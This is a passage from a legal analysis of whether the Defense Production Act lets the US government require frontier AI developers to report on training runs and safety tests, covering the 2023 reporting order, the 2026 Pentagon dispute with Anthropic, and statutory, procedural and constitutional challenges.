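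The timing is a serious problem for this argument, because Congress never renewed the Act while the AI reporting requirement was in force. It renewed the Act in August 2018 and not again until November 2025. The pandemic orders, the formula orders and the 2023 reporting requirement all came between those renewals, and Trump revoked the reporting requirement ten months before the second.

The later renewals are weak evidence that Congress tolerated the pandemic uses. Two of the three were in stopgap funding laws, which members vote for mainly to keep the government open. A legislator who voted for one of them in September 2026 was not expressing an opinion on using the Act for infant formula, let alone on using it to require reports about AI training.

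Congress can also renew the Act despite deep unease about it. Phil Gramm, then chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, called the Act perhaps the "most powerful and potentially dangerous American law" after President Bill Clinton used it during California's energy crisis, according to the National Taxpayers Union. Congress kept the Act in force anyway. The House bill to modernize the Act would limit priority orders, which also suggests that some of the bill's supporters think Presidents have used Title I too freely.

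### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the government came close to using Title I on a frontier AI developer. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the military from using Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those terms, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the new terms by that Friday.

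In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) wrote that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, and argued that the legal answer depended on exactly what the government demanded.

#### Three possible demands

The law would have supported the Pentagon if it had only wanted faster access to the same Claude that other customers used. Officials regularly use the Act's priorities power to speed up orders, including orders for software. But Anthropic was not making the Pentagon wait, so this power would not have settled the dispute.

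The more likely demand was for the same model without the contract's restrictions, and Rozenshtein thought both sides had reasonable arguments about it. The government could argue that it wanted an existing product on different terms, and the allocation power lets the President set "conditions". Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service it sold and that it offered no one an unrestricted Claude.

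Commerce's regulations gave Anthropic some support. They normally let a company reject a priority order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, but Commerce can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government, but noted that Presidents have barely used that power since the Korean War.

The third possibility was an order to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused such work. That would look much more like making a new product. James Baker, who wrote in 2021 about the Act's uses for AI, has argued that if Congress wanted to force companies to make things they do not ordinarily supply, it should have said so clearly. Rozenshtein compares the demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One federal magistrate judge refused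 to order Apple to help. The government would have a stronger basis under the Act than it had then, because Congress wrote the Act to compel production. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment, if judges regard a developer's training choices as expression.

On March 3, a week after the threat, the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on the pipeline, and part of its reasoning would help the government in a case like Anthropic's. It concluded that the power to allocate "services" includes the power to compel production, because the Act defines services to include developing an industrial resource or a critical technology item. The government could argue that retraining a model fits that definition. But the opinion dealt with an oil company that wanted to produce more oil, and it does not bind courts.

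#### Why a report is a lighter demand

Any of the contested Title I orders would have burdened developers far more than the 2023 reporting requirement. A developer that files a report can still choose which model to build, on what terms to sell it, and to whom, whereas a compelled contract removes at least one of those choices. An order to retrain a model would remove the most important one, the choice of which model to build. Rozenshtein calls the move from Biden's reports to Hegseth's threat an "enormous escalation" and points out that Republicans had condemned the reports as overreach.

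Rozenshtein also thinks Biden's requirement made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but did not show that every demand on an AI company is lawful. The first claim slightly overstates what the requirement achieved. No court upheld it and Trump revoked it, so it shows only how one administration interpreted the Act.

The threat would help the government somewhat in justifying a future reporting requirement. Administrations of both parties have now treated frontier AI as covered by the Act, and the Pentagon evidently wanted Claude badly enough to consider compelling its supply. That makes it easier to describe frontier training as part of the industrial base. But a threat is weaker evidence than an order, because officials can threaten to use the Act without settling on a legal theory or defending it in court.

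#### How the dispute ended

Amodei refused to give way, and no Title I order is known to have followed. Instead, on February 27 and March 3, Trump and Hegseth punished Anthropic by labeling it a supply chain risk, telling federal agencies to stop using its products and barring defense contractors from doing business with it.

Federal judges have since reached opposite results on two versions of the label. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic and called the government's supporting record "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticizing them, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. She also considered it contradictory that Hegseth proposed to compel Anthropic's help under the Defense Production Act and then, days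 later, called the company a security risk.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic was considering a further appeal. Neither court reviewed a Defense Production Act order, so the limits of Title I for AI remain as uncertain as they were in February.

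A defender of AI reports could use part of the appeals court's decision, in which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform national security work. On that view, how a developer trains and controls its model affects whether the armed forces can rely on the developer as a supplier. BIS made a similar argument in 2024 when it proposed to ask about reliability. But the decision let the Pentagon stop buying from a company that was already selling to the military. Developers with no defense customers could fairly say that the decision gives Commerce no reason to question them.

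## Whether a reporting duty is regulation that Congress did not authorize

Critics of the 2023 reporting requirement argued that, whatever information section 705 lets officials request, the Biden administration used a defense production law to begin regulating AI. This objection fails against the requirement as a whole, because Congress expressly gave the President power to demand reports and the order did not stop anyone from building or selling a model. The objection is stronger against the demand for safety test results.

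### The critics' case

On March 21, 2024, a House subcommittee held a hearing on whether Biden's AI order exceeded his powers. The House Oversight Committee's transcript, *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), shows a disagreement largely along party lines. The Republican chairwoman, Nancy Mace, called the order's use of the Defense Production Act executive overreach and "quite frankly, illegal". She cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general, who argued that the Act lets the government promote and prioritize production but not act as a gatekeeper for new technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the order had turned a law meant to encourage production into an "expansive regulatory edict".

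Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, made the most detailed argument in his written testimony, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Chilson pointed out that officials usually use the Act to spur production, and that even section 705 surveys mostly help them decide where to spend Title III money. Chilson argued that section 4.2 of Biden's order would produce only "reams of filings", not more AI, and would discourage production by burdening the developers of the largest models.

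Critics also pointed to the order's wider aims, such as preventing bias and protecting workers. Chilson noted that Congress usually handles such problems through consumer protection, civil rights and labor laws. Mehra suspected that officials wanted the reports mainly to plan future regulation, which fits this criticism, as does White House adviser Ben Buchanan's remark about making sure systems were safe before their release.

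A duty to report test results can also pressure companies to run tests, because few developers would want to tell the government in writing that they had never checked whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Chilson warned that courts might adopt the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) testing standards as the standard of care in injury suits, in which case a developer that ignored them might have to pay damages. The reports would also have gone to BIS, which decides applications for export licenses. A company that needed a license might change its practices after a pointed follow-up question from the agency, even if BIS had no power to order the change.

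Finally, critics worried about how far the power could extend. Mace asked the witnesses whether the government could use the same justification to demand sensitive plans from firms in any emerging technology. Thierer and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute said yes, and Chilson said the order offered "no limiting principle". The National Taxpayers Union feared that the executive branch would become a gatekeeper for AI.

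### Production and restriction

The order's defenders at the House Oversight Committee hearing relied mainly on Congress's failure to act. Representative Gerry Connolly, a Democrat, said that Congress had left a vacuum and the President had an obligation to address an urgent subject. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution agreed that the administration had turned to the Act because Congress had not legislated. These arguments may justify the policy, but they do not help its legal case, because Congress's failure to pass a new law does not expand the powers granted by an existing one.

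The government has better replies in the Defense Production Act itself, which restricts companies as well as promoting production. It lets the President block foreign takeovers of American companies, and a priority order requires a supplier to serve one customer before another. In 1950 the Act also included wage and price controls.

Another problem with the objection is that Congress let the President conduct surveys, which don't produce anything. The fact that section 4.2 would not have created any new computing clusters is therefore little reason to think Commerce couldn't ask where the existing ones were.

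Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, considers the "production, not restriction" objection as legally dubious as the objection that there is no emergency. Despite some concern about executive overreach, Bullock declines to estimate a lawsuit's odds of success because they would depend on the details. That assessment is fair. The "production, not restriction" objection is too broad, but critics are right that the purpose of the reports matters.

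Section 4.2(a) of the order required only reports, but some of the critics described testing requirements. Huddleston told the subcommittee that developers would have to "submit to government-run red teaming", and the attorneys general wrote that companies would have to conduct tests based on federal regulations.

The hearing's evidence on past practice was also inconsistent. Representative Tim Burchett asked whether the government had ever used the Act to extract information from companies instead of encouraging production. Thierer and Chilson both said they knew of no earlier case. But Chilson's written testimony acknowledged that officials commonly use section 705 for industrial base assessments, which depend on information from companies. Chilson may have meant that nobody had used the Act this way for a regulatory purpose, a narrower and more defensible claim that Chilson made later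 in the hearing.

### Whether the order's other aims count against the reports

Chilson counted 136 deliverables in Biden's order, including 17 reports, 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations. Chilson accepted that the President had authority for many of them, particularly those on the government's own use of AI. In accepting some parts of the order and rejecting others, Chilson judged it provision by provision, and a court would do the same.

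Section 4.2(a) itself had little to do with fraud, bias or jobs. For example, the interim rules on red-team results would not have required a developer to report bias in its hiring model. The opening sections, which state the wider aims, also mention biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

Even if Commerce has the power to require the reports, a challenger could still argue that the government's stated purpose was a pretext. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted that the Commerce Secretary had the power to ask about citizenship on the census, but it rejected his decision to do so because the reason he gave, enforcing voting rights law, appeared contrived.

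To win on this ground, a company challenging an AI reporting requirement would probably need internal records showing that officials had little interest in an industry study. Buchanan's remark would not be enough, since officials can want models to be both safe for the public and reliable for the armed forces. Showing that the answers might influence later regulation would not be enough either, because almost any useful survey influences some later policy. A judge could ask whether Commerce would still need the information if nobody planned to regulate AI. Commerce would clearly still need to know the location and size of computing clusters.

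### When reporting becomes regulation

A reporting duty puts pressure on companies to run tests but does not legally require them to, and under the interim rules a developer with no results could have said so. Public disclosure rules often change what companies do by exposing them to embarrassment. Reports under section 705 would have lacked most of that effect, because its confidentiality rule would normally have kept customers and journalists from seeing the answers.

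The order was less clear about what applied after NIST issued its testing guidance. It then called for the results of tests based on that guidance, but did not explain what a developer should do if it had run none. The natural reading is that the developer could report that it had no results. If Commerce had instead treated the lack of results as a violation, it would have turned the duty to report into a duty to test, which section 705 does not authorize.

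Commerce could also have regulated through its follow-up questions, for example by returning a developer's answers as incomplete until the developer adopted a particular security measure. No evidence has emerged that BIS did this with the survey it sent in January 2024. A court would have more reason to worry about a future rule that let officials decide when an answer was good enough but didn't say what a complete answer must contain.

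The Institute for Law & AI memorandum distinguishes between tracking AI development and licensing it. Bullock thinks a comprehensive licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. The memorandum describes how a government might attempt partial licensing under Title I, by allocating scarce chips only to companies that met its conditions. Bullock calls that an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of the Act. It would be the backdoor licensing that the National Taxpayers Union feared, because a company that didn't meet the conditions could not get the chips it needed. The 2023 reporting requirement set no conditions for getting chips.

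Chilson and others also argued that reporting would indirectly hold back production. Chilson told the hearing that developers might keep their models below the threshold to avoid having to report. That seems unlikely for the companies BIS had in mind, because a developer able to pay for a run of 10^26 operations would hardly give it up to save a few hundred hours of paperwork. Developers might more plausibly be deterred by fear of what officials would do with the answers, but any such action would require a later decision, which the developer could challenge separately.

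### The nexus test

The best-known test courts use to decide how far a President can go under a broadly worded statute is whether the order has a nexus to the statute's purposes. The test comes from cases about the Procurement Act of 1949, which governs how the federal government buys things. No court is known to have applied it to section 705, but the two laws are similar enough for a judge to borrow it. The Procurement Act lets the President issue directives that he considers necessary to carry out that Act, and section 705 lets him demand information that he considers necessary or appropriate to administer the Defense Production Act.

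#### What *Kahn* decided

The test appears in the D.C. Circuit's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). President Jimmy Carter had set voluntary limits on wage and price increases to fight inflation, including 7 percent a year for wages. He then required companies seeking government contracts worth more than $5 million to certify that they complied with the limits. Labor unions sued, arguing that the Procurement Act did not give him this power.

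Six of the nine judges upheld Carter's program. They held that any order under the Procurement Act must serve the Act's goals of "economy" and "efficiency", and found a "sufficiently close nexus" between those goals and the wage and price limits. The limits would probably hold down the prices the government negotiated with contractors. If they also slowed inflation across the economy, the government would later pay less for everything it bought. The judges added that their decision did not give the President a "blank check".

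This test was generous, because only part of the benefit came directly from the government's own contracts and the rest depended on a prediction about the whole economy. The majority also gave weight to earlier Presidents' use of the Procurement Act for social and economic goals, especially to stop contractors from discriminating against workers. It discussed a 1964 ruling in which the federal appeals court in Philadelphia found support for the anti-discrimination orders in both the Procurement Act and the Defense Production Act's declaration of policy.

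#### What *Reich* decided

Mehra relies more on the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Reich* (1996), which struck down President Bill Clinton's order barring the government from contracting with employers who permanently replaced workers during a lawful strike. In Mehra's account, the judges emphasized the need for a clear nexus and refused to accept that a President could do anything that might save the government money.

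Clinton's order failed because it conflicted with federal labor law, not because it lacked a nexus. The commentary *AFL-CIO v. Allbaugh* explains that the court held that the National Labor Relations Act preempted the order. In a later case, the D.C. Circuit (2003) cited *Reich* for the principle that labor law can override the government's contract terms when the government acts as a regulator rather than an ordinary buyer.

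The holding in *Reich* would therefore help an AI company only if the reporting duty conflicted with another federal statute, and critics have not identified such a statute. The judges' remarks on the limits of presidential power are more useful to a challenger because they support Mehra's argument that officials must do more than assert that AI reports could somehow benefit the country.

#### The contractor vaccine mandate

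Courts disagreed about how to apply these precedents when President Biden required federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19. His September 2021 order relied on the Procurement Act and affected companies that employed roughly a fifth of American workers. The government argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, so contractors would finish their work sooner and at lower cost.

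Three federal appeals courts ruled against the vaccine mandate for federal contractors in 2022 and early 2023: the Fifth Circuit in *Louisiana v. Biden*, the Sixth in *Kentucky v. Biden* and the Eleventh in *Georgia v. President of the United States*. The judges accepted that the Procurement Act was broad but doubted that a power over purchasing could extend to a medical decision that also affected workers outside their jobs. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that Congress wanted the government's purchasing system to be efficient but had not told the President to make contractors' workforces more efficient.

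The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023). It found a close enough connection between vaccination and efficient contracting, and thought the major questions doctrine did not apply to a President's own actions. Biden ended the mandate a month later, and the court later vacated its decision because the dispute was over. The Supreme Court never resolved the disagreement.

The judges disagreed partly about what to examine. The Ninth Circuit asked whether the order's result would help the government buy efficiently. The courts that ruled against Biden also examined the means, asking whether a vaccine requirement was the kind of measure Congress had let him impose.

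#### Applying the test to training reports

The approach in *Kahn* would help the government defend most AI reporting requirements. The court in that case accepted a prediction about national inflation as the connection between wage limits and government purchasing. The connection between a study of who can train advanced models and the supply of AI for defense is easier to show. The government would still have to describe that connection, which Biden's order did only in general terms.

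The stricter approach in the vaccine cases also helps the government if it requires only reports, because section 705 mentions reports, while the Procurement Act does not mention vaccines. Congress chose this means itself, which leaves only the purpose of particular questions in dispute. A duty to run safety tests would be much more vulnerable, because a judge could view it, like the vaccine mandate, as a new kind of obligation attached to a general power.

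*Kahn* differs in a way that favors companies. Businesses in that case could avoid the wage and price limits by not selling to the government, and Carter's order carried no civil or criminal penalties. A developer cannot avoid section 705 by giving up government contracts, and willfully refusing to answer is a crime. A judge might reasonably expect a closer connection before letting officials impose such a duty on a company that has never worked for the government.

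Under either approach, the question about pathogens would still be the hardest to connect to supply, and saying that AI could be dangerous would not be enough to explain the connection.

### The major questions doctrine

A company could also ask a court to apply the major questions doctrine, which would require clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine against policies including student loan cancellation and rules on power plants. When Mehra wrote in January 2025, it was uncertain whether judges would extend the doctrine from agencies to a President's executive orders, but Mehra thought it at least conceivable that they would.

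#### The tariff decision

*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* concerned a power that the President himself claimed. Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a President "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Act did not authorize any tariffs.

Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts applied it in a part of his opinion that only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough to decide the case. Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented and would have upheld the tariffs. The doctrine has wider support than this count suggests, since The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal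 blog, found that four separate opinions embraced it, though in different ways.

The decision therefore did not produce a majority for applying the doctrine to presidential orders. But three justices have now applied it that way, which gives a challenger more support than Mehra had. The dissenters might also be more receptive in a case about domestic AI companies, since one of their main objections was that the doctrine does not belong in foreign affairs.

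#### Cost and number of firms

The AI reports would have cost very little compared with the policies in earlier major questions cases. BIS estimated that the reports would take a total of 5,000 hours a year, which would cost $5 million even at $1,000 an hour. The student loan program was worth $430 billion. Roberts put the amount at stake in the federal ban on evictions during the pandemic at nearly $50 billion, or nearly 10,000 times the cost of the reports. In the tariff case, the government predicted that the tariffs would reduce the national deficit by $4 trillion.

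Mehra argues that the true cost of the reporting requirement could be much higher, because companies would need specialist staff and might release products later. But the duty did not include a waiting period, so a developer could release a model while preparing its answers. Mehra gives no dollar estimate, and the delays would have to be enormous to bring the cost close to the costs in the earlier cases.

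The small number of companies affected also favors the government. In 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a workplace vaccine rule that covered 84 million people, while BIS thought that at most 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds. The major questions doctrine concerns the significance of the power that officials claim, so a short questionnaire doesn't fall under it just because the companies that must answer may be extremely valuable.

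#### Political significance and novelty

AI was already a major political subject when Biden issued his order. Chilson cited a tracker that listed 78 active AI bills in Congress in March 2024, and Mehra counted 694 in state legislatures that year, of which 80 became law. Mehra suggests that this much state activity shows Congress had not fully addressed AI, which raises doubts about the President's authority to act alone. That is a good argument against using an old statute to decide how the country should regulate AI, but a much weaker one against collecting information, which leaves Congress and the states free to decide that themselves.

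The requirement's novelty helps the challenger somewhat more. In the tariff case, Roberts thought it significant that no President had used the emergency law to impose tariffs in its half century of existence. The government has long used section 705 for industry surveys, so a company would have a stronger argument that the continuing reports and safety results were new than that the whole requirement was unprecedented.

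The best argument for treating the reports as a major question is that the power to require them might have no limits. If section 705 let officials demand regular safety reports about any important product, the power would be vast even though its first use was small. The government would have to show a judge where the power stops. It could point to the definition of "national defense", the requirement that the information be needed to administer the Act or study industry, and the requirement that officials define the scope of each inquiry. But it can rely on these limits in court only if it follows them when writing the questions.

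#### Express text

The wording of section 705 is the government's best answer. All six justices in the Supreme Court's majority joined the part of Roberts's opinion that examined the text of the emergency law. Congress listed nine things a President could do to foreign transactions, such as investigate, block or prohibit them, but did not mention tariffs or duties. The majority would not read such an important power into the general word "regulate".

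Section 705 is the opposite case, because Congress listed information, reports, records and inspections in it. Roberts also observed that Congress usually grants tariff powers explicitly and with strict limits. Section 705 similarly names the power to demand reports and sets conditions on scope, duplication and confidentiality.

The same reasoning would count against an order that required more than reports. The government could not add testing, licensing or security upgrades to section 705's list just because they would help someone collecting reports. In the tariff case, the government argued that tariffs must be allowed because they were milder than the bans the law permitted. The majority replied that tariffs were a different kind of power. A judge could likewise say that ordering a company to run a test is a different kind of power from ordering it to report, even if the test is cheap.

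#### The national security setting

The government could argue that the major questions doctrine should not apply to a national defense statute. Kavanaugh's dissent gives this argument some support, saying that Congress ordinarily wants to give Presidents flexibility on national security and foreign policy, so judges should read such statutes as written. Mehra expects that courts would defer to an order about security vulnerabilities, partly on the similar argument that the President has independent constitutional power over foreign affairs.

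That argument has two weaknesses for AI reports. First, Kavanaugh's main examples, such as detaining enemy fighters and settling claims against Iran, had a strong foreign element, and he stressed that the tariffs did not apply to goods made in America. A demand for an American company's records about its work in America is much more domestic. Second, Roberts and the two justices who joined him rejected a foreign affairs exception for tariffs, because in peacetime the Constitution gives only Congress the power to impose them. They left open whether there is an exception for other powers, and the three justices who avoided the doctrine did not need to decide whether there is one.

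Calling the Defense Production Act an emergency law would not help the government either. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett rejected an exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes, and the argument would be in tension with the government's position that section 705 applies in peacetime. The government would have a safer argument if it accepted that the doctrine might apply and relied on the word "reports".

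### If the statute does not authorize the reports

If section 705 did not cover the reports, the President would have little else to rely on. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not use his general constitutional powers to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Defense Production Act then contained a procedure for taking property, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions. Mehra cites the case to show that judges will not simply accept a President's view of his own authority. The case also undercuts Connolly's argument at the House hearing, because urgency did not let Truman act without Congress. However, *Youngstown* adds little to a challenge if section 705 does authorize the reports, because the President would be using a power that Congress gave him.

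### The strongest argument

The critics' best argument is that some of the questions in the 2023 requirement lacked a sufficient connection to defense supply. This argument relies on limits that Congress wrote into section 705, so justices who disagree about the major questions doctrine could all accept it. A judge could adopt it without ignoring the word "reports", finding that a few hundred hours of paperwork is a matter of vast significance, or settling what role the doctrine has in national security.

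This argument would probably not defeat the whole requirement, but a judge could block only the question about pathogens. That would still be a substantial victory for a company that mainly objected to handing over its red-team results.

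## How the order must be made, and how a company could fight it

Even if section 705 covers every question the government wants to ask, a court can still block the questions if the government didn't follow the required procedure. This is often a company's quickest argument, because a judge can stop a badly prepared questionnaire without deciding what "national defense" means. In February 2024, four weeks after BIS sent out its AI survey, a federal judge in Texas halted another agency's mandatory survey one day after the plaintiffs sued.

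### Letter, subpoena or regulation

Section 705 lets the President demand information by regulation, by subpoena or in some other form, which in practice has mostly been a letter with a questionnaire.

| | Letter or survey | Subpoena | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | Firms that BIS writes to | The person it names | Everyone who fits its description |
| Public comment under section 709 | None | None | At least 30 days |
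| White House paperwork clearance | Needed for ten or more respondents | Usually not needed in an investigation of one company | Needed |
| How long the duty lasts | Until BIS accepts the answer | Until the person complies | Indefinitely, if the rule so provides |
| If the company refuses | Subpoena, or prosecution if willful | Court order, then contempt, or prosecution if willful | Court order, or prosecution if willful |

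The survey regulations that BIS published in the Federal Register in 2015 allow it to exempt a firm that has been in business for less than a year, has no presence in the United States, or would have to spend an undue amount of time answering. An AI laboratory founded eight months earlier could therefore ask for an exemption, but the time to respond would keep running while BIS considered the request. A confidentiality agreement with a customer does not excuse a firm from answering.

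If a firm does not answer, BIS may issue a subpoena. If the firm ignores the subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. The U.S. Code gives a person under subpoena the right to a lawyer and to a record of any testimony. A company can keep its original records at its usual offices if it supplies certified copies.

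BIS can send letters quickly, but only to firms it knows about. Winston & Strawn's client alert *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) explained that nobody has to report under the existing survey regulations until BIS issues a survey. If BIS had imposed its quarterly reporting duty by letter to every large developer, a company could have argued that the letter was really a regulation and that BIS had skipped the public comment period.

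Biden's executive order left the Commerce Secretary to impose the reporting duty, so a company would normally have challenged the letter or rule that Commerce issued.

### The Act's own rulemaking procedure

Most federal agencies make regulations under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires them to publish a proposal and consider the public's comments. Section 709 of the Defense Production Act exempts regulations made under that law from this procedure and substitutes a similar one. The agency must publish the regulation in the Federal Register, allow at least 30 days for comment, consider every comment, and respond in writing when it issues the final version.

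Section 709 requires a comment period of at least 30 days, while the ordinary law sets no minimum. BIS allowed exactly 30 days for comments on its 2024 proposal. Section 709 is looser about when a rule takes effect. Agencies usually have to wait 30 days after publishing a final rule before it takes effect, but section 709 contains no such delay.

An administration that needed to act quickly could use the exception for temporary regulations. The responsible official must find that "urgent and compelling circumstances" make the usual procedure impracticable, and publish that finding with brief reasons. The regulation can then apply at once, but the agency must still take comments for 30 days before making it final. A President worried about a particular new model could impose reporting this way within days. The official would need evidence that the government could not wait a month, which would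 be hard to supply for a routine quarterly report.

Section 709 leaves these regulations open to review by judges. It exempts them from sections 551 through 559 of Title 5, but the provisions that let a court set aside arbitrary or unauthorized agency action are in sections 701 through 706. The history supports this reading, because before 1992 section 709 excluded almost everything done under the Defense Production Act from the whole Administrative Procedure Act, and Congress replaced that language with the narrower exemption.

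The government might still object that Commerce was exercising the President's power. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency" whose actions courts can review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Some trial judges have extended that immunity to officials using power the President delegated to them, but others have refused. The objection is weaker for a Commerce regulation than for an executive order, since Congress expected agencies to write regulations under the Defense Production Act and told them how. Even if the objection succeeded, a company could still argue that the demand exceeded section 705, as the unions in *Kahn* did under the Procurement Act.

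### The Paperwork Reduction Act

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get clearance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before it asks ten or more people or organizations the same questions within a year. OMB then issues a control number, which the agency must display on the form. Nobody can be punished for ignoring a request that lacks a valid number, as BIS acknowledged in its 2024 Federal Register notice. A company can raise this defense at any stage, including at a criminal trial.

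At most 15 companies are above BIS's thresholds, but trying to avoid the Paperwork Reduction Act by writing to only nine of them would be risky. OMB's regulations presume that questions addressed to all or most of an industry involve at least ten respondents. They also treat any reporting duty in a generally applicable rule as meeting that number, however few companies it covers at first.

#### How BIS cleared the 2024 AI survey

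BIS appears to have sent the January 2024 survey under its standing clearance for industrial base surveys, control number 0694-0119. Its 2025 request to renew that clearance, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, lists five surveys that BIS had conducted since the previous renewal. One is a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment", and no other known BIS survey fits that title.

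The companies that received the survey therefore probably could not have ignored it on the ground that it lacked OMB clearance. The renewal request does not include the survey's questions or the number of recipients, so it does not show whether BIS stayed within what OMB had approved. But according to BIS's 2015 regulations, OMB reviews every survey before BIS distributes it.

#### Whether the same clearance could cover quarterly reports

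The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to use the same control number for its quarterly rule. That would have given companies a better argument, because OMB's regulations do not let an agency materially change a cleared set of questions without going back for approval. A permanent duty to give notice of training runs is a different kind of collection from the existing surveys. According to BIS's request, those surveys usually ask for three years of past data and one year of estimates, and BIS typically finishes its report within 12 to 18 months of another agency asking for it. In 2015 BIS called the surveys "one-time exercises".

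The draft rule's deadlines were another difficulty. OMB will not normally clear a request that gives people less than 30 days to prepare a written answer, unless the agency shows a substantial need. BIS's draft gave companies 14 days for corrections and seven for clarifications. The quarterly schedule was acceptable, because OMB's rule on frequency applies only to reports due more often than quarterly.

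BIS could have solved both problems by requesting a separate clearance and explaining the short deadlines. A company would then have had little to argue, because the Paperwork Reduction Act bars courts from reviewing OMB's decision to approve questions in a regulation. These defects can delay a reporting requirement, but a competent agency can fix them in a few months.

### How cryptocurrency miners stopped a survey

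In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistical agency, ordered 82 Bitcoin mining companies to report their electricity use (Rowe, 2024). The agency had gotten quick clearance from OMB through an emergency procedure, which is available when the normal wait is reasonably likely to cause public harm. Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued on February 22.

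The agency offered not to penalize anyone before March 25, but Judge Alan Albright would not rely on that promise because it did not bind the other defendants and would soon expire. He found that the agency's facts fell "far short" of justifying an emergency request (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, February 23, 2024). He also rejected the agency's estimate that the survey took 30 minutes, after the plaintiffs showed that they had already spent more than 40 hours on it.

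Albright barred the government from requiring the plaintiffs or the association's members to respond, and told it to set aside any answers it already had. The parties settled on March 1. Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024) called the terms very favorable to the miners. Fortune (2024) reported that the agency withdrew the survey. According to the plaintiffs' statement in Disruption Banking's *The U.S. Department of Energy and Energy Information Administration Agree to Discontinue* (2024), the agency also had to destroy the information it had collected.

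An AI developer could copy the miners' strategy but not their main argument, because BIS used a standing clearance for its 2024 survey and did not need to claim an emergency. The miners could also object that the government planned to publish sensitive business information, but a developer usually couldn't, because section 705 normally keeps answers secret. Albright's decision has little weight as precedent because he ruled on a temporary order after a single hearing, but it shows how quickly a judge may act when officials rush to prepare a demand for information and threaten to punish those who don't comply. If the government used section 709's exception for temporary regulations, a court would scrutinize its claim of urgency in the same way.

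### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and a demand for a company's records or reports can count as one. The leading case is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, and then required them to report how they were complying. The producers objected that the commission was fishing for violations. The Supreme Court upheld the demand and compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate just to make sure nobody is breaking the law.

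Under *Morton Salt*, a compelled report is reasonable if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is "not too indefinite" and the information is "reasonably relevant" to the inquiry. The government does not need a warrant or any suspicion of wrongdoing.

Most of a quarterly training report would meet these conditions. A developer can tell exactly what BIS wants when it asks for the location of a cluster, or for any training run above 10^26 operations planned in the next six months, and both are plainly relevant to a study of who can supply advanced AI. Red-team results are relevant too if BIS has a legitimate reason to study how reliable the models are. The authority condition adds nothing to the earlier checks, because a question that section 705 does not allow is already unlawful.

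BIS's catch-all category of "other information" is the most likely to be too indefinite. But the draft required developers to answer only the specific questions BIS sent them, so a judge would probably wait to see what BIS asked.

The fact that the reports recur makes little difference under the Fourth Amendment. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected banks' Fourth Amendment objection to rules requiring them to report large domestic currency transactions. Like the duty BIS proposed for AI, the banks' duty was continuing, applied without suspicion and depended on a numerical threshold. Unlike section 705, Congress had passed the banking law specifically to obtain such reports, but that difference concerns the agency's authority more than whether the search is reasonable.

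Companies would have much more protection if officials wanted to enter a data center. Section 705 mentions inspecting premises, but the government generally needs a warrant to inspect a business whose owner refuses.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. A requirement that developers publicly warn customers about their models could raise a serious objection, particularly if a developer disagreed with the warning. But section 705 reports go to the government in confidence, and most of their contents are plain facts of the kind companies routinely give officials, for example on tax returns.

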